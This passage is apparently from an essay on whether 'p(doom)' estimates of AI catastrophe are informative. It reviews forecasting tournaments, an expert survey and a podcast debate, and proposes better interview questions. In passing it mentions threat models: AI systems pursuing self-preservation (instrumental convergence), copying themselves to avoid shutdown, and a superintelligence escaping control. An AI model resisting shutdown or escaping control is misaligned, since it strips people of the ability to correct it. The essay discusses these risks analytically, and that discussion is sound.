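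The answers to 38 of those questions were known by 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, people's accuracy on them had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that anyone who puts some trust in these estimates should prefer the forecasting experts' lower ones to the AI experts', and the results on AI progress don't support that. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across the four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. The experts' better record on these questions is a reason not to choose the lower estimates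 by default, though it doesn't show that the experts' estimates of extinction risk are right.

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* goes further and argues that a p(doom) gives no information about the world because nothing can show it to be mistaken. The institute would rather have researchers make predictions that could turn out to be wrong, such as whether a model that passes a safety test will behave differently once people are using it.

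Liron Shapira replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accusing them of misunderstanding the basics of subjective probability. The accusation mostly misses their point, because they accept that people can have such probabilities and doubt only that governments should act on them.

A better objection came from Aryeh Englander, a reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They also wrote that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. Englander asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. He liked their idea of choosing policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but he wanted policies that also help if the risk is high.

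They answer that anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has to justify it, and those who don't want restrictions have less to prove. People who think everyone's life is at stake will probably put the burden of justification on AI companies instead.

The unreliability of the numbers matters more for some decisions than others. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the risk, and a government counts an AI catastrophe as 1,000 times as bad as the cost of the rule. The rule is worth adopting if

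0.1 × p(doom) × 1,000 > 1

which means a p(doom) above 1%. The tournament's median estimates, 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts, fall on either side of that, so the government would have to decide whom to believe. But if it counts the catastrophe as 100,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.01% and both groups' estimates favour the rule. An unreliable number can settle a decision if every plausible value leads to the same choice.

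### What the number tells the person asking

*In partial defence of p(doom)*, another LessWrong post, treats the number as the start of a conversation. Its writer imagines asking someone who develops AI at a leading company. If they said less than 1%, the writer would assume they probably hadn't heard the arguments and would explain them. If they said 80%, the writer would skip the arguments and discuss what someone in their job should do. A worried person who gives an honest number also shows newcomers how serious they think the danger is, and the newcomers can then ask why.

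The writer concedes, among other things, that people copy one another's estimates and may hesitate to give one that those around them would find odd. The writer doesn't recommend spreading the term, and instead offers a longer question, "How likely do you think it is that AGI would cause extinction of humanity?", which specifies the outcome but not a date.

Shapira agrees that if nearly everyone's p(doom) were between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But he says that more than a third of his guests don't accept that range, and either dispute the idea of giving a probability at all or give one as low as 0.1%. He estimates that the question yields only about one bit of information, equivalent to a yes or no, but he thinks it's the most important bit because people's policies often follow from it. His way of asking isn't neutral, though, since he said in a February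 2026 talk that he asks guests why their p(doom) isn't above 50%, like his.

If people's answers vary with what they know or believe, we can learn something about those people from the answers. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers some indirect evidence. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

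Field asked how well people knew eight technical concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". He didn't ask for a p(doom), despite the paper's title. Four of the concepts came from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

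People who knew more about AI safety were generally more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the connection was often weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

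Field suggests that some skepticism may come from not knowing the research. Causation could also run the other way, since people worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also supported the survey, so they probably had similar views to begin with. Even the most alarming of the short passages Field had respondents read barely changed their minds.

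This suggests that a p(doom) carries some information about what a person has read and how they think of AI, assuming that more worried people give higher numbers. The number can still be inaccurate, because someone can study an idea closely and be wrong about it.

Someone can know the arguments well and still give a very low number. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the subject and the median worried participant spent 31. Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well. At the end, the skeptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%.

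### Better ways to ask

An interviewer can learn most by stating the outcome and the date. When the institute asked its two groups about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and widespread misery, the skeptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The worried group's estimate was a third higher than the skeptics', whereas for catastrophe by 2100 it had been over 160 times as high. The institute changed both the outcome and the date, so it's unclear which change mattered more. But a host who asked only for a "p(doom)" could have gotten either result.

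Asking people to assume that somebody builds human-level AI helps when they disagree about whether that will happen, as Ruth and Martin did. It would have changed little for the institute's two groups, because both thought such AI was likely. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. Dividing by those figures raises the skeptics' probability of catastrophe only from 0.12% to about 0.13%, and the worried group's from 20% to about 23%. The groups disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, which the worried group expected in 2045 and the skeptics in 2450. A host could ask guests to assume that this has happened.

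Asking guests for their reasons first lets them work out an estimate before giving one. Liam revised his p(doom) after going through the arguments with Shapira, but Shapira was arguing for a higher number. A host who wants the guest's own opinion should therefore ask for the reasons and then mostly keep quiet.

Hosts should also let guests say that they had no estimate before today, since a similar question removed most of the made-up opinions on the fictitious Public Affairs Act. A guest could still invent an estimate out of pride, but it would be easy not to.

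The question "What would change your mind?" shows what an estimate depends on. In one of the institute's worked examples, a skeptic at 1% sees a 20% chance of some warning sign by 2030. The estimate would rise to 3.37% if the sign appeared and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. The two possibilities average out to the original 1%:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

For the institute's groups, one of the best real warning signs would be a finding by METR or a similar organisation that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the institute calculated that learning whether this had been found would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant. The question is good for finding out why people disagree, but they will probably still disagree afterwards.

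### One exchange, rewritten

In November 2025 Shapira hosted a debate about banning superintelligence between the physicist Max Tegmark, who supported a ban, and Dean Ball, who opposed one and had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Shapira asked Ball for his p(doom) if governments added no more regulation. Ball asked whether doom meant human extinction. Shapira said it meant that or something nearly as bad, such as half of humanity dying and the rest becoming cavemen again. Tegmark asked whether a permanent *1984* would count, but nobody answered him. Ball then took doom to mean AI systems taking over the world and killing large numbers of people, and said "0.01% or something like that".

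A few minutes later Shapira asked Tegmark for his p(doom), this time without a definition. Tegmark said that if companies could legally launch a superintelligence and worry about lawsuits later, it was "definitely over 90% that we lose control". He and three students had calculated that a popular proposal for controlling a superintelligence would fail 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. "Wow. 0.1% versus 90%," said Shapira, overstating Ball's estimate tenfold.

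Ball counted only outcomes with mass deaths, but Tegmark counted any loss of control. Tegmark also assumed that somebody would launch a superintelligence, while Ball thought the leading companies would hold back a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark later explained that he was quite optimistic, because he didn't think China would allow a race to build something nobody could control. Ball thought it very likely that AI would lead to a society in which a small group held power and a large underclass had little say. If Shapira had told Tegmark that a permanent *1984* counted, Ball might have given a much higher p(doom).

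Shapira could have put the following questions to both men and had them write down their numbers before either heard the other's.

| What the question is for | Wording |
|---|---|
| Earlier estimate | Had you put a number on this before today? It's fine if you hadn't. |
| Reasons | Suppose companies build AI that can do nearly all work better than people, and governments add no new rules. What do you expect to happen, and why? |
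| Outcome and date | In that case, how likely is it that people permanently lose control to AI by 2100? How likely is it that most people die because of AI by then? |
| People's choices | How likely is it that governments really won't add any rules? |
| Changing your mind | What could happen by 2030 that would double your estimates, or halve them? |
| Policy | Which new rule would you accept now? |

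This would take ten minutes instead of one, and the answers would be harder to put in a video title. A host with less time could ask only the question about outcomes and the one about policy.

The debate suggests how they would have answered the last question. Tegmark said he would be very happy to start with a single light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case before launch that their AI won't overthrow the US government. Ball imagined a law under which the Supreme Court would vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He wouldn't support it, but it wouldn't worry him much, because he expected the judges to vote nine to nil that the model was safe. He was more afraid that a regulator would start blocking useful models over other harms, such as job losses. Tegmark agreed that this could happen. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how far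 they could trust a regulator to stick to its job, which the audience couldn't have learned from either man's p(doom).
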